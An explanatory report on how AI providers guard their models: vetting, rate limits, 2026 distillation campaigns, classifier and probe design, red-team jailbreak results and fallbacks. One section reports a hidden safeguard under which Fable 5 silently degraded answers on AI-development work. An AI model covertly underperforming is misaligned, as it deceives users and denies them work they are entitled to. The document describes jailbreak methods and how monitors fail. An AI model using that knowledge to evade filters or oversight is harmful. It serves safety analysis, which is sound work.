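Biologists have had to wait longer. Fable 5 still sends questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Claude Opus 5, and Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) acknowledges that this makes it unusable for professional biology research and drug development. To address this, the company's Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive biology safeguards. R&D World reported that Anthropic developed the program with the US government and at first invited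 only selected US organizations. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that it had enrolled the first participants, but did not say how many. It has since written that other AI companies are taking similar steps in biology.

### Whom vetting excludes

Fable 5's treatment of biology and hacking questions drew a backlash from AI researchers as soon as the model launched, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*. Vetting helps some users, but its requirements favor established institutions in rich countries.

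In cybersecurity, Defense Access is the highest level open to people who work alone. A small testing firm without a recognized accreditation or a recently credited discovery can apply for the next level if it has been registered for at least a year, has two testers with certificates in offensive security, and can show evidence of a job from the past 12 months. A talented newcomer may have none of these. Access can also depend on academic rank. Anthropic's free and discounted plan for scientists, which is separate from its vetting programs, accepts applications only from principal investigators or their equivalents, so a junior researcher needs the head of the lab to apply.

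The objection is weaker at the lowest level. Defense Access is open to independent researchers, volunteer maintainers of free software and people who hunt for bugs for rewards. To get Mythos models, they need a paid plan, a photo ID and a description of their work. A researcher's account for AppSec Santa describes running into Claude's safeguards one morning and getting Anthropic's approval by the afternoon, under the program's earlier rules. That is only one applicant, but it suggests that vetting need not be slow.

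Selecting users by geography is harder to defend. A biologist in Nairobi could not have joined a program that began by inviting US organizations, however good her credentials. The case for security tools is a little different, because a hospital in Kenya benefits when a Glasswing partner repairs software that the hospital also uses. But Glasswing does not let the hospital's staff search their own systems with Mythos. Glasswing had reached about 200 organizations by June. Anthropic has said that it intends to extend the program to more countries, and that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and software maintainers will probably need the most advanced security tools.

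Keeping the group small left few accounts to steal, which may have protected the models. By September 2026 Anthropic had caught seven Chinese labs copying its public models through covert accounts, but had seen no attempts to copy Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview. Opening these programs to hundreds of thousands of users would address much of the complaint about exclusion, but it would also give relay operators many more keys to steal and people to bribe.

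## Limiting how much each account can do

After admitting a customer, a provider still caps how much the customer can use its models. These caps limit the damage from a stolen key and slow down anyone who keeps retrying a forbidden request, but they do much less against someone who controls thousands of accounts.

### How the limits work

Providers limit each customer's request rate, token use and monthly spending. They also cap how many requests a customer can have in progress or waiting at the same time. Anthropic, for example, lets customers in its lowest standard tier have up to 200,000 requests waiting in its queue for non-urgent work. A customer that reaches any one limit has to wait, even if it is far below the others.

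Anthropic's *Rate limits* names the token bucket as the company's method of rate limiting. These "tokens" are permits to send requests, not word fragments, so it is easier to call them credits. Suppose the gardening app may send 60 requests a minute:

1. The bucket starts full, with 60 credits.
2. Each request uses one credit. If the app sends 50 requests at once, they all go through and 10 credits remain.
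3. The bucket gains one credit a second until it is full again. After 20 seconds it holds 30.
4. If the app now sends 40 requests, 30 go through. The other 10 fail with an error, which usually tells the app how many seconds to wait.

The app could send up to 120 requests in its first minute, 60 from the full bucket and 60 from the refill, but only 60 a minute after that. A smaller bucket would allow the same average rate with smaller bursts. Anthropic warns that it might enforce a limit of 60 requests per minute as one request per second.

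The same method works for text if each request uses up as many credits as it has tokens. But nobody knows the length of an answer in advance. Anthropic counts the answer's tokens as the model writes them. OpenAI counts the larger of the maximum length the customer has allowed and its own estimate from the request, so a customer that sets a high maximum can run out of quota early.

Both companies also limit how fast usage can grow. OpenAI advises customers who send more than a million input tokens a minute to increase their traffic by no more than 50% every 15 minutes.

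The table shows the standard limits for Claude Fable 5.2 in December 2026 and for GPT-6 Astra in November. The OpenAI figures come from *OpenAI API Rate Limits* (Cable, 2026).

| Provider and tier | Requests per minute | Tokens per minute | Monthly cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Start | 4,000 | 500,000 in, 100,000 out | $500 |
| Anthropic, Build | 10,000 | 1.5 million in, 300,000 out | $1,000 |
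| Anthropic, Scale | 13,000 | 4 million in, 800,000 out | $200,000 |
| OpenAI, Build | 5,000 | 1 million | $500 |
| OpenAI, Launch | 10,000 | 4 million | $5,000 |
| OpenAI, Grow | 15,000 | 40 million | $200,000 |

For sustained use, the monthly spending cap can matter more than the limits per minute. If input cost $10 per million tokens, a Start customer sending text at the full rate would reach the $500 cap in 100 minutes on input alone. Anthropic would then pause the customer's access until the first day of the next month, unless it agreed to a higher limit.

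### Limits for capacity and limits for safety

OpenAI gives three reasons for its rate limits: preventing abuse, sharing access fairly and managing the load on its servers. Its example of abuse is someone flooding the API with requests to disrupt the service, which is also a capacity problem.

Most of the published limits seem designed to manage capacity and payment. Anthropic, for instance, doesn't count most cached text, which it has recently processed and can reuse with less computation. A customer with a quota of 2 million input tokens a minute could send 10 million if 80% of them came from the cache. This makes sense for managing servers, but caching part of a dangerous prompt doesn't make it safer.

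Access to higher tiers also depends heavily on how much a customer spends. An OpenAI customer reaches the Build tier after buying $5 of credit and the Grow tier after buying $500, according to Cable. The upgrade is automatic and multiplies the token limit for GPT-6 Astra by 40. Spending $500 is some evidence that a customer is serious, but little evidence of what the customer wants to do.

Some limits do have a clear safety purpose. Anthropic may start new customers in an Evaluation tier, with lower limits than those in the table, to prevent fraud and abuse. It raises the limits as the customer builds a history. Customers can also set lower limits for themselves. If the gardening company gives an experimental project its own workspace with a cap of $50 a month, someone who steals that project's key can't run up a bill of thousands of dollars.

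OpenAI's rate limits apply to organizations and projects, not to individual end users. One user of an app could therefore make thousands of attempts at a forbidden request within the app's allowance, or use up the allowance and lock out the app's other users. OpenAI recommends that its customers cap each user's activity and consider cutting off or manually reviewing anyone who exceeds the cap.

### What a limit buys against repeated attempts

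Someone who tries often enough can get past a safeguard that nearly always works. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that all *n* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the chance *p* of an attempt succeeding is 1 in 10,000. An attacker needs about 6,930 attempts for a 50% chance of succeeding at least once. At one attempt a minute per account, this takes 4.8 days with one account and 69 minutes with 100 accounts.

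Real limits are much looser than one request a minute. A Start customer can receive 100,000 tokens a minute from Fable 5.2, enough for 100 answers of 1,000 tokens each. At that rate, a single account could make all 6,930 attempts in 69 minutes. Providers could set a lower limit, but this would also slow every honest customer in the tier.

Improving the safeguard helps whether an attacker uses one account or many. If *p* falls to 1 in 100,000, the times grow tenfold, to 48 days with one account and about 12 hours with 100 accounts.

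A limit is more useful if the provider acts during the delay it creates. Suppose the provider bans every account after 50 failed attempts. Each account then has about a 0.5% chance of success, and the attacker needs about 139 accounts for a 50% chance of at least one success. The protection then depends on how hard it is to get accounts, and relay services can register them in bulk.

The formula is only a rough guide, because real attempts aren't independent. People learn from failures, which raises their chances on later attempts. But if a filter blocks a request every time, sending it again achieves nothing.

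### The distillation campaigns of 2026

Model stealing, a form of distillation, means training a model on the answers of a competitor's model. Usage limits should be better at stopping this than other kinds of misuse, because it usually takes a very large number of answers.

In its September 2026 report, Anthropic published enough figures on four of the seven Chinese labs it accused to estimate how many exchanges each account made. An exchange is one request and its answer.

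| Lab and period | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its peak | Nearly 3 million in a day | More than 3,500 | About 860 |
| Zhipu, ten days | 770,609 | 273 | About 280 |
| Xiaomi, 20 days | More than 400,000 | More than 1,500 | About 13 |
| Moonshot, ten days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | Under 6 |

The Zhipu average is accurate only if all the exchanges came from the 273 accounts, which Anthropic's report does not make clear. None of the four averages shows differences between accounts.

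Even Alibaba's average is only one request every 100 seconds. Under Anthropic's current limits, a Start customer can send 1,000 requests a minute to the older Opus models that Alibaba targeted. A Scale customer can send 10,000 a minute, or 14.4 million a day, though its token quota or spending cap might stop it sooner. The labs therefore probably spread their traffic mainly to hide it and to survive bans, rather than to get around the request limit.

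Moonshot's accounts would have been especially hard to spot by volume. Anthropic found that Moonshot was forwarding requests from users of its own model, Kimi, to Claude and showing them Claude's answers. An account that sends six requests a day looks like an occasional user's, and real people had written these requests.

A lower cap on each account would have had little effect. In a letter reported in June, Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts to Alibaba over about six weeks, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026). If Anthropic had allowed 100 exchanges a day per account, Alibaba would have needed about 30,000 accounts at its peak, not many more than it had already used. No plausible cap would have stopped Moonshot, because a limit of five requests a day would make Claude useless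 to most customers.

Banning groups of accounts also had a limited effect. Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, but Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another pool. Some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, which suggests that the labs were using the same relay networks. SenseTime, one of the labs that bought conversation transcripts, didn't need accounts to get that data.

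In February, Anthropic reported 16 million exchanges by Chinese labs through 24,000 accounts, according to Lawfare. In September, it attributed more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba between May and July, and more than 23 million to Moonshot. Some of the increase may reflect better detection, but Anthropic's limits did not prevent harvesting on a very large scale.

### How the companies and governments responded

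Moonshot declined to comment to Bloomberg on the September report, and DeepSeek did not answer a query sent outside office hours, according to the Taiwanese news report *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* (林, 2026). Alibaba had not responded to a request for comment on the June letter when the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* covered the accusation in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The article quoted Tian Feng, who called the claims an attempt to hold back Chinese technology. Tian used to head a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic later accused too.

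China's commerce ministry had rejected similar accusations by the US government on September 9, the day before Anthropic's report. It called distillation a common and neutral technique and pointed out that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). This is a fair answer to general objections to distillation, but it doesn't address the fake accounts or explain why Kimi's users were getting answers from Claude.

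Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and outsiders can't check its counts. The US government has given its claims some support, but it also has an interest in the dispute. On September 8, the NSA, the FBI and CISA named five of the same seven labs, along with the company StepFun. They described millions of requests to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. The agencies may have relied partly on the providers' own data, so their advisory is not fully independent evidence.

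### Limits on linked accounts

To restrain campaigns like these, a provider has to apply limits to groups of accounts that the same people control. One account sending 860 requests a day is unremarkable, but 3,500 linked accounts sending 3 million between them stand out. Anthropic now tries to attribute suspicious accounts to a specific organization so it can act against them together instead of banning them one by one. When it sees signs that someone is reselling Claude, it can also require users to verify their identity.

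Such a limit covers only the accounts that the provider has linked, and Alibaba's move to another pool shows how quickly an organization can switch to fresh accounts. Linking accounts too readily can restrict unrelated users. Students at one university, for example, may share an internet address and send similar requests around exam time. If a provider treated them as one customer, they could all lose access because of a few heavy users.

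The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy doubts that companies can close the gaps in enforcement on their own. Its paper *AI Distillation Attacks* recommends that the US government consider trade restrictions and sanctions against the organizations behind distillation campaigns. These measures could raise the cost of a campaign even if the provider missed some accounts, but they depend on correctly identifying who ran it.

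Tighter limits on every account would be simpler, but they would most restrict honest customers with heavy workloads. A developer running several coding agents, which send a new request at each step, could plausibly make more than 860 requests in a working day. MindStudio, which sells tools for building AI agents, advised developers to retry projects they had abandoned under Anthropic's earlier, stricter limits.

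If the gardening app suddenly became popular in the first week of April, it could hit its monthly cap and stop working until May unless Anthropic raised the cap. Anthropic could reject some of the app's requests even sooner if its usage grew too quickly.

Cable recommends that businesses with heavy traffic send requests to a second provider whenever the first one limits them. Respan, which published this advice, sells software for doing so. This keeps a legitimate product running, but each provider then sees only part of the product's traffic and has less information to distinguish it from a covert campaign.

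## Filtering requests and responses

Rate limits don't depend on what a request contains, so a user can ask a dangerous question without exceeding them. To catch that question or its answer, a provider has to check the content itself. Filters range from simple comparisons with a list to language models trained to check content.

### Types of filter

| Filter | What it checks | Strength | Weakness |
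|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | Words in a request or answer | Fast and easy to explain | Flags harmless uses and misses synonyms |
| Hash matching | Digital fingerprints of files | Very few false positives | Recognizes only known files |
| Moderation endpoint | Whatever the customer sends it | Works alongside any model | Does nothing unless the customer acts on the result |
| Input classifier | The request | Can act before the model answers | Misses requests that look harmless on their own |
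| Streaming output classifier | The answer, as the model writes it | Can stop an answer partway | Misses answers in coded language |
| Exchange classifier | The request and answer together | Harder to fool with coded language | Costs more to run |
| Probe | The model's internal activity | Needs very little extra computing | Needs training for each model |

A keyword filter that blocks the phrase "nerve agent" would stop a gardener from asking whether an insecticide resembles one, but a chemist could get past it by using a chemical formula instead.

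Hash matching computes a file's hash and compares it with a database of hashes of known files. An ordinary hash changes completely if someone alters one pixel, so services that search for known child abuse images use perceptual hashes, which stay similar after resizing or compression. Neither kind can detect an image that is not a copy of a known one.

A moderation endpoint is a separate service that scores text or images for categories such as violence and self-harm. OpenAI has offered one since 2022. The gardening company could send each user's message there first and reject any that scored too high. The endpoint helps customers enforce their own rules, but it doesn't protect the provider from a customer who never uses it.

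### Building a classifier

Anthropic has published unusually detailed accounts of its Constitutional Classifiers, which it designed mainly to keep people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe the first version. The process runs roughly as follows:

1. Staff write a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the filter should allow and what it should block. For chemical weapons, the list allows explanations of high-school chemistry and blocks help with purifying restricted chemicals. Without the first half of the list, the classifier would block far more harmless chemistry.
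2. A language model without training to refuse writes requests and answers of both kinds. Software translates and paraphrases them and rewrites some in the style of known jailbreaks. Another model invents new attacks.
3. Anthropic trains a language model on these examples to score text for harm. It adds harmless requests written by contractors to reduce false positives.
4. Staff choose a threshold. Suppose the gardener's question about insecticides scores 0.4 and a request for a nerve agent recipe scores 0.97. A threshold of 0.5 blocks only the recipe, while a threshold of 0.3 blocks both. Sharma and colleagues first capped the false positives they would accept, then picked the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks within that cap.
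5. People and automated programs attack the system, a practice called red-teaming.
6. The provider can run the filter on live traffic without letting it block anything, to see how often it would have done so. Anthropic did this for a month with its 2026 version.

If a new threat appears, staff can edit the constitution and repeat the process.

Red-teaming has to cover the software around the classifier as well as the classifier itself. In a test of an early prototype, a bug let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer, which made it seem that a participant had found a universal jailbreak.

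### The 2025 classifiers

The first version used one classifier for the request and another for the answer. After every token, the output classifier estimated whether the complete answer would be harmful and cut it off if the estimate passed a threshold. Claude could therefore still display text as it wrote, though a user might read the beginning of an answer before the filter stopped it. The input classifier also learned to block attempts to agree on a code with the model, because the output classifier couldn't interpret a coded answer.

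Anthropic first tested a prototype filter by offering people up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that would make Claude answer ten forbidden questions. The 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying, but none got answers to all ten with even half the detail an unguarded model gives. However, the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which was too much for a usable product.

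Anthropic then built a more practical version, focused on chemical weapons, and tested it on 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts. The classifiers reduced the share that succeeded from 86% with Claude's training alone to 4.4%, according to Anthropic's research summary, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025).

The 4.4% figure comes from a fixed set of prompts, but real attackers adapt. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to try to make its system answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The system withstood these attempts for five days. By the end of the seventh day, four participants had answers to all eight questions, and Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak.

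The public test was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker might have to find out in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal operation it could have updated them after the first success.

Anthropic focuses on universal jailbreaks because making a weapon takes many steps. Suppose a project requires detailed answers to ten questions, and a jailbreak has a 60% chance of producing each answer. The chance of getting all ten is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. Sharma and colleagues use a similar simplified model. This model assumes the steps are independent, and someone with scientific training might manage with partial answers.

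### The 2026 classifiers

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found two weaknesses in the earlier design. Attackers could scatter a harmful request through harmless-looking text, or have the model disguise its answer. In both cases, each classifier checked either the request or the response, but not both together.

These tricks also made the model less useful. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74% on a set of difficult science questions, but it scored 49% under one such attack and 32% under another. The gap between the two attacks worried the researchers because it suggested that someone could find a trick that reduced the model's performance less.

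Anthropic's first remedy was an exchange classifier, which evaluates the answer alongside the request. If a user and the model call a dangerous chemical a "food flavoring", the answer may look like a recipe, but the request can reveal what the term means. The exchange classifier roughly halved the rate of serious jailbreaks but required more computing. Anthropic therefore added a first classifier that used less computing and passed only suspicious exchanges to the exchange classifier.

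In the final design, a probe does the first check. As a model processes text, it computes many internal numbers, called activations, for each token. The probe multiplies each activation *a* by a learned weight *w* and adds up the results:

*z* = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *b*

Here *b* is a constant, and a high *z* indicates a harmful exchange. The model has already computed the activations, so the probe needs only about 1/20,000 as much computation as even a small separate language model. The probe averages the score over neighboring tokens so that one odd word does not trigger it.

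Training the probe is hard because each example has one label for the whole exchange, but the probe must score every token. Suppose two answers open with the same paragraph about insecticides, and only one goes on to describe a nerve agent. Ordinary training would push the score for the harmless shared paragraph toward a 50% chance of harm. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight the error at each token in proportion to e^*z*, where *z* is the averaged score. Tokens with high scores then dominate the training, and the shared opening counts for little. The method also heavily penalizes a high score anywhere in a harmless answer, because one such score would be enough to cut the answer off.

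On live traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to a second classifier, a specially trained version of Claude Haiku 4.5. The system combined the two scores, giving the probe a weight of 0.55 and the classifier 0.45. If the probe's score were 2 and the classifier's were −3, the result would be 0.55 × 2 + 0.45 × (−3) = −0.25. With a threshold of zero, the system would allow the answer despite the probe's high score.

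The combination performed better than either part alone because the two tend to make different mistakes. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* adds that an attacker can write text that manipulates the model's output, but has much more trouble manipulating its internal activity.

### What the red-teamers found

Anthropic paid outsiders to attack each design, offering up to $35,000 in the later rounds. They had to find a single technique that produced detailed answers to eight questions about weapons. Anthropic counted a technique as a high-risk vulnerability if it worked on more than five of the questions.

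| Design | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 attempts | Techniques that worked on all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 4 |
| One exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final design, and Anthropic reports that they found no "universal jailbreak", meaning a technique that gets answers to all eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's. The one high-risk vulnerability they found worked on at least six of the questions.

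Even if nobody finds a universal jailbreak in a paid contest, one may still exist. In a footnote about the design with two exchange classifiers, Cunningham and colleagues disclose that experts outside the contest found universal jailbreaks for that design, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

The rates are less conclusive than they look because they are based on so few vulnerabilities. At the oldest design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about four vulnerabilities instead of one, and luck could explain part of that difference. Anthropic also changed some of the questions, the rewards and the protected model between rounds. The evidence for the exchange classifier is somewhat stronger, because three designs that used one all had lower rates than the design that didn't.

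### Filters at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI also screens in stages. In its 2025 systems, according to Cunningham and colleagues, a fast classifier first identified sensitive topics such as biology, and a second classifier that needs more compute ran only on the conversations the first had flagged. Anthropic's first stage screens for jailbreak attempts instead. Sorting by topic is simpler, but it sends many harmless biology questions to the second stage and could miss a request disguised as another subject.

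OpenAI has since added probes that look for signs of hacking. It can also hold back its answer to a suspected user while it runs further checks. This keeps the user from reading the start of a harmful answer, which a streaming filter can't guarantee, but it makes innocent users wait.

Google has let API customers set some filters. In 2025 its Gemini API scored content for harassment, hate speech, sexual material and dangerous activities, and customers chose how likely harm had to be before a filter blocked the content. An app for crime writers could therefore be more permissive than a homework app. Customers could not turn off protections against content that endangers children.

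### The safety margin

A provider that considers missed attacks much worse than false positives can deliberately block requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a safety margin. For hacking, it divides requests into four groups:

- clearly harmless requests, which the filter allows
- probably harmless requests, which fall in the safety margin
- ambiguous requests, such as finding security flaws in a program, which could serve attack or defense
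- harmful requests, such as building a chain of attacks on software

Anthropic designed the filter for Claude Fable 5 to block everything except the first group. It set a wider margin than in any earlier launch because it wanted to release the model's other abilities quickly.

The biology filter was even broader. At launch it blocked almost all biology questions, so a gardener who asked about a plant virus would probably have received an answer from a weaker model. In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the filter's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail and retrained the classifier, which reduced biology fallbacks by about 85%.

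A provider can also reduce false positives by forbidding less, without making its classifier more accurate. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity, partly because the company now lets the model look for software flaws, though it still forbids developing ways to exploit them.

### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

The safety margin also lets Anthropic grade jailbreaks. A minor jailbreak gets the model to answer a request within the margin or, in some cases, an ambiguous request. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one dangerous task, such as attacking a particular program, while a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of dangerous tasks.

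By the end of June, Anthropic considered all the reported jailbreaks of Fable 5 minor, including the one that preceded the model's suspension that month. It found that weaker models could do what Fable 5 did in that case, which supports its view of that jailbreak. But around the time of Fable 5's launch, the UK AI Security Institute had sometimes got the model to complete several steps of malicious tasks, so calling all the jailbreaks minor seems generous.

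Anthropic is drafting a more precise scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how much more it lets an attacker do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little work it takes to use, and how easily other people could find it. A technique that helped even experts, worked on many targets at the first try and was already circulating online would score high on all four.

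Fable 5's hacking filter uses the same two stages as the 2026 classifiers, with training data weighted toward long tasks that an agent carries out in many steps. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes a test in which another AI agent tried to make the model complete short hacking tasks. The attacking agent had up to 400 turns and could back up whenever the filter blocked it. It succeeded on 5% of tasks with Fable 5 and 57% with Claude Opus 4.8.

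In a public contest to break a close copy of these safeguards, about 100,000 attempts produced no universal jailbreak. Two jailbreaks each worked on a single, fairly simple task. Contestants could not automate their attacks through the API or return to an earlier point in a conversation after being blocked, so a well-equipped attacker might do better.

In long tasks, a filter may also lack enough evidence to flag misuse until the work is well under way. When Anthropic ran Fable 5 on a test of attacks against Chrome's JavaScript engine, the filter flagged 407 of 410 runs, but only after an average of 27 turns. The early turns may have been harmless preparation, though an attacker could keep whatever the model had produced by then.

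### Responding to a flag

Refusing is the simplest response. It leaves a legitimate user without an answer, but it is useful when a weaker model's answer would also do harm. Anthropic blocks a request outright if it is an attempt to extract the internal reasoning of Claude Opus 5, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*. This is probably because a weaker model's reasoning would also help someone train a competing model.

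With a fallback, the user still gets an answer. If Opus 5.5 receives a flagged question about virology, Claude's app sends it to Opus 5 and tells the user which model replied. The conversation then stays on Opus 5 until the user switches back. If the flagged text is still in the conversation, it may trigger the filter again. The user may not have written that text, because the filter also checks files, search results and anything else the model reads.

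Fallback can preserve much of a model's usefulness. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of programming and other command-line tasks, Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 in 20.9% of its attempts and still scored 84.3%. If those attempts had counted as failures, it would have scored at most about 79%. The same model without these safeguards scored 88%. In ordinary use, at least 95% of early sessions involved no fallback, according to Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026).

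A fallback is only as safe as the weaker model, so that model needs filters too. Fallbacks also require work from API customers. By default, the API returns a refusal with a reason, and the customer must choose a substitute model or turn on automatic fallback. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* tells developers to plan for this. The API reports a refused request as successful, so if the gardening app only checks for error codes, its user might see a blank reply.

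A provider can also ask for verification, as Anthropic does when it points security professionals to its Cyber Verification Program. This takes longer than a fallback, but it gives the provider information that the request doesn't contain. For example, two people can ask for the same attack code when only one of them has permission to test the system.

The provider can also give a worse answer without telling the user. In June 2026 Anthropic tried this with Fable 5.

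### Anthropic's hidden safeguard

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9 with visible safeguards for hacking, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model. It also included a hidden safeguard for people developing advanced language models, covering work such as building large training systems and designing AI chips. According to the original system card, quoted by the software developer Willison (2026), Anthropic would make Fable 5's answers less effective in these cases rather than switch to another model. It would do this by changing the prompt, steering the model's internal activity or applying small trained adjustments to the model.

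Anthropic said it worried about speeding up AI development at companies whose safeguards might be weaker than its own. Its terms already banned using Claude to build competing models, but it expected some developers to ignore the ban. It estimated that the hidden safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic and fewer than 0.1% of organizations.

Researchers objected at once. Willison did not want a model that "silently corrupts its replies" in order to slow down work that might conflict with Anthropic's goals. Dean Ball, a policy researcher, called the practice "shockingly hostile", according to Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work*. Anthropic had disclosed the restriction, but in a 319-page system card that few users were likely to read. Engadget reported incorrectly that the model's documentation had not disclosed it.

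Anthropic gave way within two days. It apologized and said that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as flagged requests about hacking and biology already did. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), it explained that users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. It said a hidden safeguard could target requests more narrowly, with very few false positives, and be released sooner.

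This argument has some merit. An attacker who sees a block knows the attempt has failed and can reword the request and try again. If the model instead gives a plausible but mediocre answer, the attacker may not realize that a filter was involved. Anthropic would then have less need for a wide safety margin, and the filter would affect fewer innocent users.

A user who gets a false positive from a hidden safeguard can't report it, retry with another model or ask for an exemption. A researcher might spend days on the model's bad code and blame their own design. The provider also loses complaints that would help it find its mistakes. Anthropic's safeguard affected only 0.03% of traffic, but nobody outside the company could tell which requests were affected, so anyone who got a poor answer about AI development had reason to suspect it.

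Publishing the policy further weakened Anthropic's case. A rival laboratory could read the system card and compare Fable 5's answers with another model's, but an ordinary researcher would be less likely to check. So the hidden safeguard might have misled innocent users more often than the companies it was meant to slow down.

*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the System Card*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, argued that Anthropic could legitimately keep others from using its models to build rival ones, whether for safety or for commercial advantage, but had made a serious mistake by hiding the restriction. Willison welcomed Anthropic's decision to make the restriction visible but wanted the company to drop it altogether. Anthropic kept it, and later added a similar visible filter to Opus 5.5.

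## What filters cost in computing, delay and wrongly blocked requests

A filter has to check millions of harmless requests to catch a few dangerous ones. The provider pays for the computing, users may have to wait, and some don't get an answer they should have received. Anthropic has cut the computing cost sharply since 2025. Wrongly blocked requests are now the larger problem, especially for people who work in biology and security.

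### Computing

A two-stage filter runs a cheap check on every exchange and an expensive check on the few that look suspicious. Its average cost per exchange is:

total = *c*₁ + *e* × *c*₂

Here *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the costs of the first and second checks, and *e* is the share of exchanges that the first check sends to the second.

In the first two-stage design that Cunningham and colleagues tested, a small language model checked every exchange and sent about 10% of them to a second classifier. The small model used about a third as much computing per exchange as the second classifier. If the second check takes 1 unit of computing, the design uses an average of 1/3 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43 units per exchange, less than half of what running the second check on everything would take. Because the first check ran on every exchange, it made up 77% of the total and was the obvious place to save more.

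The final design replaced the small model with a probe, which uses almost no computing. The probe sent 5.5% of exchanges on for further checking, so the average computing per exchange fell to about 0 + 0.055 × 1 = 0.055. That is roughly an eighth of 0.43, which matches the saving the researchers report.

| Design | Computing cost (oldest design = 100) | Refusals on live traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
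| One exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The single exchange classifier needed more computing than the oldest design because it used a larger model to check answers. The two-stage structure explains only part of the drop in the third row, because a newer classifier and more efficient software had already cut the computing needed to a third.

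Sharma and colleagues estimated that the original 2025 classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running Claude. They applied estimated costs per token to a random sample of requests from Claude's app. If the final design needs 3.5% as much computing as the original classifiers, it should add about 0.8%. Anthropic puts the increase at roughly 1% for Claude Opus 4.

The percentage also depends on the model that the filter protects. Opus 4 was a large model, so the filter used little compute by comparison. If a smaller model needed a fifth as much compute, the same filter would add about 5%.

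Anthropic also reports that refusals of harmless requests fell from 0.38% to 0.05%, but these figures come from different tests. The 0.38% is the increase in refusals across 5,000 conversations, or about 19 conversations. The 0.05% is the share of requests that the final design flagged in a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. When Cunningham and colleagues ran their own version of the older design on live traffic, it refused 0.073%. By that comparison, the final design reduced refusals by about a third, rather than the 87% implied by the reported figures.

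Refusal rates also depend on where staff set the threshold. For the first two designs in the table, the researchers chose thresholds that would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. The evidence for reduced computing is therefore stronger than the evidence for fewer wrongly blocked requests.

### Delay

A filter that uses little computing can still delay the answer if the user has to wait for it. Suppose a model takes 0.5 seconds to start its answer and another ten seconds to finish, and a check takes 0.3 seconds.

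| When the check happens | First words appear after | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Before the answer starts | 0.8 seconds | Misses harm that shows only in the answer |
| While the answer appears | 0.5 seconds | The user may read the start of a harmful answer |
| After the model finishes, with the text held back | 10.8 seconds | Everyone waits for the full answer |

Anthropic's exchange classifier combines the first two methods. It checks the request, then checks the answer in batches as the model writes it. It also saves its earlier computations, so it doesn't have to reprocess the whole conversation for each batch.

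OpenAI gives developers a similar choice in Guardrails, its software for adding their own checks. By default, according to OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking*, users see nothing until every check has finished. The alternative checks the request first, then shows the answer as the model writes it. OpenAI labels this option "Fast but Less Safe" and recommends the default for products that must meet strict compliance rules.

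For its own models, OpenAI reserves the longest waits for requests and accounts that look risky. With GPT-5.6, a user who sent many suspicious requests about hacking or biology could temporarily face extra checks on every request, including those about other subjects. OpenAI sometimes offered these users GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster but less capable model without the extra checks. A security researcher might therefore have to wait longer for an answer to an unrelated question, or accept a worse one.

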